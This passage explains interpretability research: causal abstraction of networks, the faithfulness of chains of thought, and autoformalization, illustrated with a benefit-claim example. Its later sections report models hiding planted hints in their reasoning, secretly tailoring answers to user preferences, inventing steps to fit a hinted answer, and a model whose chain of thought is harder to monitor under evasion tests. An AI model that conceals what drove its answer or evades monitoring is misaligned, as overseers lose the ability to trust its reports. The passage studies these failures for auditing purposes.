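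The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if one can translate between them so that matching interventions have matching effects. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. A map ω turns i into an intervention on the algorithm, and a map τ turns the network's state into a state of the algorithm. The condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The condition therefore covers runs that would never occur without interference, as well as ordinary ones.

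Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of identical diamonds matches a pair of identical smiling faces, but not a pair made up of a smiling face and a frowning one. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

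A simplified version of their hand-written network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) + ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

An output of 0 means the pairs match. If the first two inputs are equal, units h1 and h2 are both 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1, and which one depends on which input is larger. Together, h1 and h2 correspond to the algorithm's first comparison.

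On the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs are "same" and y is 0. In the source input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair is "different", so h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. Transplanting both units makes y equal to 1, meaning no match, as expected from the algorithm. Transplanting h1 alone changes nothing, because neither unit encodes the comparison by itself. With the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. The algorithm has only one value for "different", so the rest of the network must treat these values the same way as the earlier ones, and transplanting both units does again make y equal to 1.

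### Finding the variables in a trained network

Trained networks rarely store each of an algorithm's variables in its own unit. Suppose a network uses two quantities, p and q, but one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, so neither unit corresponds to p. If p is 1 and q is 2, the units hold 3 and −1. To change p to 5 and leave q alone, a researcher has to change both units, to 7 and 3. The algorithm's variables become visible only after a change of coordinates.

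Geiger and others had earlier found this kind of mixing in a network that had learned the task with two pairs of objects. They could not match the algorithm's comparisons to any groups of units, but they could after rotating the coordinates, using a method called *distributed alignment search* to find the rotation. The method starts from a guess at the rotation, transplants activity between many pairs of inputs, and compares each output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors, leaving the network's weights fixed. They measured interchange accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in the fitting.

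This procedure also works on large networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits a 2023 study by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with making interchange interventions practical for large language models. The task in that study was to determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts, which requires two comparisons joined by "and", like a small set of benefit rules. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers working with networks of this size can be seen as aiming for an approximate abstraction, and the share of transplants with the predicted effect measures how close they get.

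One network can also use different algorithms for the same kind of question. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied problems such as whether Leo is taller than Zoe, given that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe. A system can step through the premises from Leo to Zoe, which resembles forward chaining. If it has learned the heights beforehand, it can instead compare two stored ranks.

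Chaining steps should be less accurate for distant pairs because they need more steps. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a chain of three succeeds only about 86 per cent of the time. Comparing ranks should be more accurate for distant pairs, because imprecise ranks are easier to tell apart when they are far apart. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to solve ordering problems in written steps, and then taught them a single ordering of seven items. Accuracy rose with distance for these familiar items, but it fell with distance when the items were new and the premises were in view, and the networks then needed more steps for distant pairs.

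Interventions inside these networks supported the same division. Comparing ranks depended on how the network arranged the items internally, and stepping through premises depended on the mechanism that directs attention to particular parts of the input. Of 18 large language models, 15 showed both distance patterns, but this result concerns only accuracy, so it is weaker evidence of how the models work internally. Anyone who says that a network runs an algorithm should therefore specify for which inputs. A network that an office tested only on familiar types of claim might handle unfamiliar ones by a different method.

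Training can also replace one method with another. Geiger and colleagues cite suggestive evidence, including 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that networks begin to generalise when algorithmic structure in their hidden layers gradually replaces memorised answers.

### The triviality objection

All of these claims depend on a mapping between the network and the algorithm. Philosophers have long worried that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, any system would implement any algorithm.

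Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1988. In its simplest version, a program passes through the states A, B and A over three seconds, while a rock warms slightly and passes through the physical states r1, r2 and r3. If r1 and r3 are mapped to A, and r2 to B, the rock has run the program. A similar mapping could match the rock's states to the six lines of Ana's log, and the rock would then have processed her claim.

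David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence of states. The system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and the causal relations between those parts must match too. The rock fails this test because no part of it corresponds to Ana's income, so nobody can set her income to 1,600 in the rock and check whether the result changes to a refusal. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise by specifying which interventions must have which effects.

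Sutter and colleagues showed that this reply does not answer the objection. They proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They allowed any reversible transformation of each layer instead of only a rotation. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, and that each layer can be put into a state that leads to any given output. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

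In the three-number network, such a mapping could make every prediction hold by doing the addition itself. Suppose a layer only stores a, b and c, and never adds a to b. A complicated mapping can read all three numbers, compute a + b, and label the result as the network's variable. When a researcher transplants the value 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3), the mapping can look up a state of the layer that makes the network return 12, as predicted.

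Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such mappings can be learned. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs and compared three kinds of mapping: one that picked out individual units, a linear one, and one that was itself a neural network. Linear mappings gave much lower interchange accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network makes the comparisons mainly in the earlier layers. With the most flexible mappings, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. A flexible mapping reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

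They also tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from many stages of training. In the test sentences, two people such as Juana and Kristi find something, then Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The version with 410 million parameters began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet a flexible mapping achieved nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, even before training began, and it also worked on smaller models that never learned the task.

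The theorem does not cover these last cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task. The experiments therefore pose a more serious problem for researchers than the proof does. They show that a computer can find a mapping that makes an untrained network appear to run an algorithm, and that high interchange accuracy can be due to the mapping.

### Restricting the mapping

One response is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. Each unit in a network starts from a weighted sum of its inputs, so information that a weighted sum can extract is easy for the next layer to use. The Pythia results fit this idea. Linear mappings reached near-perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

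But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Their linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task. Researchers who used probes had a similar dispute about how complex a probe should be, which Sutter and colleagues say was never resolved.

A linear mapping can also miss an algorithm that a network does run. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. If the sizes for the first three positions were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence A, B, A would put 1.01 in A's direction and 0.1 in B's. The number 1.01 encodes both positions of A, but no weighted sum can pick out the symbol in the third position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large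 language model, though that may be partly because researchers seldom look for one.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the weak sense of implementation and set a stricter standard for explanations. They describe a circuit for the task with two pairs that compares the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and never compares the second pair by itself. One can still infer the missing comparison, because if the first pair is "same" and the final answer is "match", the second pair must be "same". This translation loses no information, so under their definition the circuit implements the algorithm with separate comparisons.

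Setting the first comparison to "same" is awkward, however, because a researcher has to fix one variable and also rewrite the mechanism for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would say that the circuit does not really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction concerns the quality of the explanation. In principle, someone could use the mapping to control the circuit completely, but it may not reliably predict what the circuit would do with unfamiliar objects or after more training.

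This reply keeps the definition simple but gives up much of what an auditor would want from it. If almost every sufficiently large network that gives the right answers implements R1 to R4 in the weak sense, then saying that a network implements them adds little to saying that its answers are right. The auditor cares about the further claim that the algorithm predicts the network's behaviour on cases nobody has tried.

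### New inputs and predicted failures

Geiger and colleagues propose judging whether a neural network runs an algorithm by testing it on new kinds of input, as one could test a child. A child who has learned to compare relations between shapes and faces should also be able to compare relations between arrows that point up or down. The child only needs to recognise whether two arrows point the same way, because the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. If the child fails, the earlier successes came from something narrower than that algorithm.

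Contrived mappings do badly on this test. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. Their flexible mappings had passed earlier tests on new sentences, so the test inputs need to differ from the fitting inputs by more than new combinations of familiar names.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to predict when a language model would go wrong. Suppose the model completes the sentence about Juana and Kristi with "Juana", the first of the two names. The researcher takes the activity that should encode "first" and transplants it into the model as it processes another sentence, about Tom and Ann, that it is known to complete correctly. If the model computed "first" in the usual way, it should now answer "Tom".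 The researcher repeats this with several other sentences. If the transplants often fail, the original answer probably did not come from the usual algorithm and is more likely to be wrong.

They tried this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, with five tasks and ten ways of altering the inputs. They compared methods by how often each gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one. On this measure, guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

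Changing the language of the names in sentences like the one about Juana reduced the model's accuracy from 98 to 83 per cent. The transplant method scored 0.997 at detecting which answers were wrong, while the model's confidence scored at most 0.767. In the price task, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign reduced accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent, and the transplant method scored 0.856, compared with at most 0.631 for the model's confidence. The transplant method did best on eight of the ten altered tests.

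This is better evidence than high interchange accuracy alone, because if the mapping itself were computing the answers, there would be no reason to expect it to predict the model's mistakes. However, on unaltered multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the transplant method scored 0.785, below the 0.810 scored by the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that such questions have little in common beyond their format, so researchers know only a fragment of any shared algorithm. They also found variables in early layers that had high interchange accuracy but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not its final answer is right.

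Errors also make it hard to say which algorithm a network is running. If a network handles every pair of objects correctly except one, it could be running the usual comparison and making an error on that pair, or running a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. The second description fits the network exactly. Geiger and colleagues point out that only under the first description has the network misrepresented the objects as the same, and that the simpler algorithm may be the better guide to new cases. For a benefits office, the choice of description determines whether a wrongful refusal counts as a mistake in applying the rules or as the correct application of rules that nobody approved.

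### How well the tests catch false claims

Researchers can test these methods on systems whose algorithms they already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, assembled ten systems with accepted explanations, including logic circuits, a simulated gas and an early microprocessor. They paired each correct explanation with faulty ones and compared more than thirty ways of telling them apart. Measures based on matching outputs or decodable information were unreliable. Some, but not all, of the measures based on interventions did better.

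Interchange accuracy detected only two of six faults that Méloux and colleagues had planted in small models. It checks only the final output, so it can miss an error in an intermediate variable when that error doesn't change the output. An explanation can also omit a part of the system that matters. For example, the three-number network might have an extra unit that stays at zero in ordinary runs but would add to the total if active. Transplanting a + b never activates this unit, so an explanation that omits it passes every test.

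Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that also disturbs the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, and can compare any of the algorithm's variables, as well as its output, with their counterparts in the network. It detected all six faults, but the same team had planted them, so independent tests would be useful. The team also says the measure does not rule out contrived mappings, because it evaluates a mapping someone has already chosen.

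Researchers can also make the opposite error and fail to find an algorithm that a system does run. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. They could observe every part of the chip, which engineers had designed in orderly modules, but the methods did not produce a meaningful account of how it worked.

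Random tests can also miss rare exceptions. For a network that ranks items, Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. In a list of ten different items in random order, this happens one time in ten. The number of tests they needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, and depended on how rare the exception was rather than on the complexity of the network. If an explanation of a benefits network is wrong for only one claimant in 1,000, such as those with exactly 12 months of registration, an auditor needs about 3,000 randomly chosen tests for a 95 per cent chance of including such a case. An auditor who knows that R3 has a threshold at 12 months can test that case first.

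## Whether a language model's written steps are a trace of its reasoning

Transplanting activity inside a network requires access that a claimant like Ana doesn't have. It seems easier to find out how a language model reached an answer, because the model can first write intermediate steps in ordinary language, called its *chain of thought*. Early models wrote one when a user asked them to think step by step, and developers now train *reasoning models* to write long ones before they answer.

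A chain of thought can look just like a derivation even when its steps are wrong or the answer didn't depend on them.

### Three tests for a chain of thought

Suppose Ana's office gives a language model the four rules and her file, to which a supervisor has added the note "I would approve this one". The model writes that Ana has held registration for 18 months and is therefore resident, that her income of 1,200 is within the limit of 1,500 and is therefore low, and that she is eligible. The office can test this chain in three ways:

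- *Validity*: Does each step follow from the rules, the file and the earlier steps? Here they all do.
- *Completeness*: Does the chain mention everything that mattered to the answer? The office can delete the supervisor's note and run the model again. If the model now refuses Ana, the note mattered and the chain left it out.
- *Causal role*: Does changing the steps change the answer? The office can replace "18 months" with "8 months" in the chain and let the model continue from there. If it still approves Ana, that step may have had no effect.

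An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. The file still contains the correct figure, 18 months, so the model may have used it despite the error in the chain.

Ana's chain passes the first test and may fail the other two. The reverse can also happen. For the claimant who earns 1,600, a model might write that the limit is 1,700 and approve the claim. That step is invalid because the file gives a limit of 1,500. But if correcting the limit in the chain makes the model refuse the claim, the step had a causal role, and an auditor can see from it exactly where the decision went wrong.

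In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use similar criteria. They define a faithful chain as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, so it can leave out details but not important causes. They also want its steps to be logically correct, though they concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

In one of their examples, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the longest side is 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without noting the change and gives the perimeter as 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the chain fails the validity test, and the answer must have come partly from a computation that the chain doesn't show.

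### What written steps make possible

There is a theoretical reason to expect written steps to matter. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each of which needs the results of the one before. Each pass produces one *token*, a word or part of a word, which the model adds to the text before running another pass to produce the next.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and the task is to find where it ends up after a long list of swaps. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A network can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers will run out of them if the list is long enough. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each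 pass through the network only has to apply one swap to the latest position.

How much a transformer gains from this depends on how many tokens it writes before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Too little to follow the cups, or to tell whether a map of one-way roads has a route between two places |
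| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not the routes |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including following the cups |
| About n² | Whether a map of one-way roads has a route |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm |

The last row includes satisfiability for Horn rules like Ana's, which forward chaining solves. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps helps.

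The negative results assume that certain classes of problem are different, as most theorists believe. The positive results concern an idealised transformer that rescales its numbers in a slightly unusual way. Training might not find the required weights, as with the networks built from circuits in the previous section. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that other researchers have shown written steps also help transformers with fixed numerical precision.

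The theory also assumes that the number of layers is fixed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which can send data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Such a model can do more serial work without writing anything. The safety experts in Fortune's report were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't see a model's reasoning steps at all.

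### Memory without a guaranteed meaning

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the transformer finds the machine's current position on the tape by adding up the movements recorded in earlier tokens. Altering a token could make the simulation go wrong, so the written steps have a causal role by design.

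But the proof does not depend on what the tokens mean to a reader. A network following the cups could record the ball's position with the words "one" to "five", or with any five other words, such as "resident", "income", "limit", "therefore" and "eligible". Those words would work equally well as memory, though a person would misread them. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning *tokens*, which carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, from reasoning *text*, which is what a reader gets by reading the same tokens as English.

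An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) also suggests that models need the intermediate results in a chain of thought, but that the wording around them matters little. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains for calculation tasks had little effect on performance. Models multiplied two five-digit numbers even better when a single special token stored each intermediate number, though this method did worse on dynamic programming problems with larger numbers.

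The theory also gives no reason to expect written steps to play a causal role when a problem is short. Ana's claim takes three rule applications, which a network with dozens of layers might complete in a single pass, before it writes anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that fit this. Chains tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well, but models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise argues that a chain's causal role depends on the task's difficulty. It measured this role by inserting errors into chains and observing what the models wrote next.

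### Training on the steps of an algorithm

Validity is hard to check in ordinary language because a sentence can have several readings. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network on the execution logs of a known algorithm and checking the logs it then produces. The 2022 CLRS benchmark supplied networks with the intermediate states of textbook algorithms as well as the answers. In 2024, the Searchformer project trained transformers to write out the steps of A* search before giving a route through a maze, and another group did the same with DPLL for satisfiability problems. But *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports that these transformer studies did not analyse whether the logs their models wrote were correct.

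Valmeekam and colleagues did this for mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained the maze, a log of A* search and a plan of moves from start to goal. The log had a line for each time A* queued or settled a cell, giving the length of the path so far and the estimated distance left to the goal.

A checker then replayed each log the model wrote. It rejected the log if a line entered a wall, jumped to a cell that wasn't next to the last settled one, or settled a cell that wasn't in the queue. It also rejected logs that led to a different plan from the one the model gave. A separate check counted a plan as correct if it reached the goal by legal moves, even if a shorter route existed.

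As a comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues trained other models on the same mazes and plans but swapped the logs between mazes, so that each log described a search of some other maze. They used two kinds of maze, one without loops and one more like a cave, with open areas and loops. Tested on new mazes of the kind they had trained on, the models performed as follows:

| Maze | Training examples | Correct plans | Valid logs among correct plans |
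|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Plans only | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct logs and plans | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped logs and plans | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct logs and plans | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like | Swapped logs and plans | 89.1% | 0% |

Models trained on swapped logs never wrote valid logs, yet they found more correct routes than models trained on correct logs. A second training run on cave-like mazes, with different starting weights, gave similar success rates of 86.8 per cent for swapped logs and 64.9 per cent for correct ones. On mazes without loops, models trained on swapped logs also did far better than models trained without logs. The logs therefore helped the models without describing a search of the maze they were solving. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens make a new problem look more like the training examples.

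Even when every step in a log was valid, the answer did not always follow from it. In 8.2 per cent of its outputs across all the test mazes, the model trained on correct logs for mazes without loops wrote a flawless search and then gave a different plan from the one the search had found.

The models also failed when the problems changed. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on loop-free mazes whose A* logs were up to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in the same range, 67.8 per cent of its plans were correct, and 87.9 per cent of those had valid logs. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, these figures fell to 16.2 and 51.8 per cent. In another test, a model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no maze, and often continued writing until it ran out of space. Real A* search solves such grids easily. By the previous section's standard, which judges a network by new kinds of input, these models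 had learned the format of A* logs without learning the algorithm.

Further training that rewarded only correct plans sometimes made the logs worse. For the model trained on correct logs of cave-like mazes, the share of correct plans rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of those plans that had valid logs fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. On mazes without loops, both shares rose. Developers often reward reasoning models for correct answers, so a model's answers can improve without its steps becoming more reliable.

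In one experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, however, the content of the logs clearly helped. They took Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it further on logs of mazes without loops, written as English sentences. Correct logs gave better plans than swapped ones on all five kinds of test maze. On mazes with long corridors, the model got 99.3 per cent of plans right after training on correct logs, 76.6 per cent after swapped logs and 78.2 per cent after plans alone. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their others, but the earlier result for swapped logs may apply mainly to small models that have never learned a language.

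### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought in ordinary English leaves out something that influenced the answer, though nobody can replay it as the checker replayed the maze logs. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The *disclosure rate* is the share of these cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint.

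Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the study's disclosure rates as 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, asking each model 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints. These included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer before, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

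Young measured disclosure in two ways. The first used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain relied on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Disclosure rate, phrases and panel | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
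| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The overall disclosure rate was 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and 82.6 per cent by the other method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with Claude as judge and first by the other method, so small differences between models mean little. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was almost twice Anthropic's figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

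Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, chains disclosed the supposedly unauthorised answer in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent and the model's supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent. The hints disclosed less often are the more relevant ones for Ana's office, because a supervisor's opinion or an earlier refusal might well influence a benefit decision, while a stolen answer key is unlikely to.

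Young also compared the chains with the final answers that users see. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, but they had been told to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss the hint in the answer itself. Either way, a claimant who receives only the final answer learns less than an auditor who can read the chain.

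In an office, such influences are more likely to come from documents than from the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested both sources on 15 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked the models for advice on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of what the user wanted to hear, either in the user's message or in a document fetched by a tool. Some signs stated the preference directly, while others were raw emails, notes or browsing records from which the model had to infer it.

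Gema and colleagues then looked at the answers that followed the preference and measured the share whose chains stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. On every model, this share was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the preference came through the tool than when it came in the message. It was also lower on every model when the preference was implicit. This test is stricter than Young's because a chain that mentions an email in passing and then agrees with it doesn't count as disclosing the decision.

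Asking the models to be more open did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told them to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring between preferences from a tool and preferences in the user's message on seven models, but widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored answers to preferences in the user's message without disclosing it.

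### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any short account of a network's computation must leave things out, and hint tests penalise only the failure to mention the hint. On three small models, they first reproduced the usual result that at least 80 per cent of the relevant chains don't disclose the hint. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots to test whether it had affected the answer. In many of their settings, the model changed its answer in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one setting in 60 per cent. In those cases, the hint alone did not produce the hinted answer, so the chain had contributed to it.

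Zaman and Srivastava also found that chains can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a supervisor's note might lead a model to write only about the points in Ana's favour, and those points might then lead to the approval. Such a chain would have a causal role and fail only the completeness test.

Their other argument is weaker. They generated 128 chains for each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one chain in 16 would disclose the professor's hint. For one model, this chance averaged almost 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that single chains omit the hint because the chains are short. But generating more chains raises this chance for any model that sometimes discloses the hint. If each chain has a 13 per cent chance of disclosing it, and the chains are independent, 16 chains give an 89 per cent chance of at least one disclosure.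 Ana's office would normally generate only one chain. For the other two types of hint, extra chains made little difference.

Some chains also misrepresent the reasoning, beyond leaving parts of it out. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, including a cosine of 0.8, and reached 4. An analysis of its internal activity found that it had started from 4 and chosen 0.8 to fit, although the chain presents 0.8 as a step towards the answer. Barez and colleagues call such chains actively misleading. They are less critical of a model that adds two numbers partly by lookup and then describes carrying, because that account omits something but can still be useful once someone has checked it.

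Researchers can sometimes detect a hint's influence without reading the chain. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding that probes applied to a model's internal activity before it wrote anything predicted whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the whole chain. The model may not have decided by then, but the chain was still not the only evidence of the hint's influence, or always the best.

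### How much weight the steps can bear

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these results. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group as the maze experiments, argues that the tokens may have no meaning that people can interpret. Valmeekam and colleagues add that any meaning might be a coincidence caused by explanations in the training data, and they advise against relying on chains to monitor safety. Young cites the argument that chains can be very informative about a model's behaviour even if they don't mirror its computation exactly.

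The maze experiments show that written steps can help a model even when they don't describe the problem. They cannot show that this is usual in large language models, and the result for Qwen3-8B suggests it is not. In the hint tests, real influences on the answer were often mentioned in the written steps, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence that there was no influence.

Suppose a supervisor's note changes the decision in 100 of 1,000 claims, and chains mention the note only when it changed the decision. If the disclosure rate is 70 per cent, an auditor who reads the chains finds 70 of the affected claims. The other 30 are among the 930 claims whose chains don't mention the note, or about 3 per cent of them. If the rate is 25 per cent, 75 affected claims remain among 975, or nearly 8 per cent. Reading the chains is worthwhile at either rate, but an auditor who assumes the note had no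 effect wherever it isn't mentioned will miss the remaining improper decisions.

Many researchers treat chains as more reliable than this. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that the chain shows how the model works. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did.

The disclosure rate can also change with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The company still aims to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but it also wants auditing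 methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

Checking validity doesn't require an estimate of the disclosure rate. A clerk with the four rules and Ana's file can confirm the three steps in Ana's case, which shows that her approval is correct under the rules even if the model approved her because of the supervisor's note. But the model might still refuse a claimant with the same income and registration whose file has no note.

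## Formal reasoning added to a neural network

A clerk can check the steps that a language model writes, but those steps may not be what produced the decision. Engineers can avoid this by using the language model only to translate ordinary language into formal rules and facts. A solver then derives the answer from them, and Ana's office gets the derivation. Alternatively, engineers can leave the decision to a neural network and use a prover to work out which parts of the input guarantee it. The office then gets a theorem about the network, which still computes its output by arithmetic.

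### From a letter to a derivation

Suppose the benefit regulation is a page of English and Ana makes her claim by letter. The office could process the claim in four steps:

1. A language model translates the regulation into formal rules, such as "resident if months registered ≥ 12".
2. It translates the letter into facts, such as "months registered = 18".
3. A solver applies the rules to the facts.
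4. The office receives the answer together with its derivation.

Researchers call this kind of translation *autoformalization*. The solver never reads the supervisor's note, so the note can affect the decision only by affecting the translation. The written steps are also guaranteed to affect the answer, because the answer is whatever they lead to.

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, are early examples of this design. Logic-LM used different solvers for different kinds of problem, and if a solver rejected the formal text, the language model received the error message and tried again. LINC translated premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some". A theorem prover then decided whether the conclusion followed. LINC repeated this with several translations of the same problem and took the majority answer.

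Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service, instead use the solver to check answers written by a chatbot. The service drafts formal rules from a company's document, such as its leave policy, and the company's staff can review and edit them. It then translates the chatbot's answer into formal logic and tests it against the rules. Approval therefore depends on two translations, one of the document and one of the answer.

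A solver can also abstain. If Ana's letter doesn't give her household size, R4 cannot apply, and the solver can derive neither "Ana is eligible" nor "Ana is not eligible". The office can then ask her for the missing fact. A language model working alone might assume a household size and continue.

But a solver may also abstain because the translation uses inconsistent terms. If the rules say "registered" and the facts say "on the register", the solver treats the two terms as unrelated, and R3 never applies. Under the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that doesn't follow from the rules and facts as false, the same mismatch leads to a refusal instead of an abstention.

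### A valid derivation of a wrongful refusal

The regulation requires registration for "at least 12 months". Suppose the language model translates this as "months registered > 12". A claimant who isn't a citizen, has Ana's income and has held registration for exactly 12 months then receives this derivation:

1. The claimant is not a citizen, so R2 does not make them resident.
2. They have held registration for 12 months, and 12 is not greater than 12, so R3 does not make them resident.
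3. Nothing else can make a person resident. The claimant is not resident.
4. Only residents are eligible. The claimant is not eligible.

Every line follows from the translated rules, the file and the closed-world assumption, so a proof checker would accept the derivation, but the refusal is still wrong. A reader can locate the error by comparing line 2 with the regulation. The two-unit network refused the same claimant, but nothing in its sums indicated a mistake.

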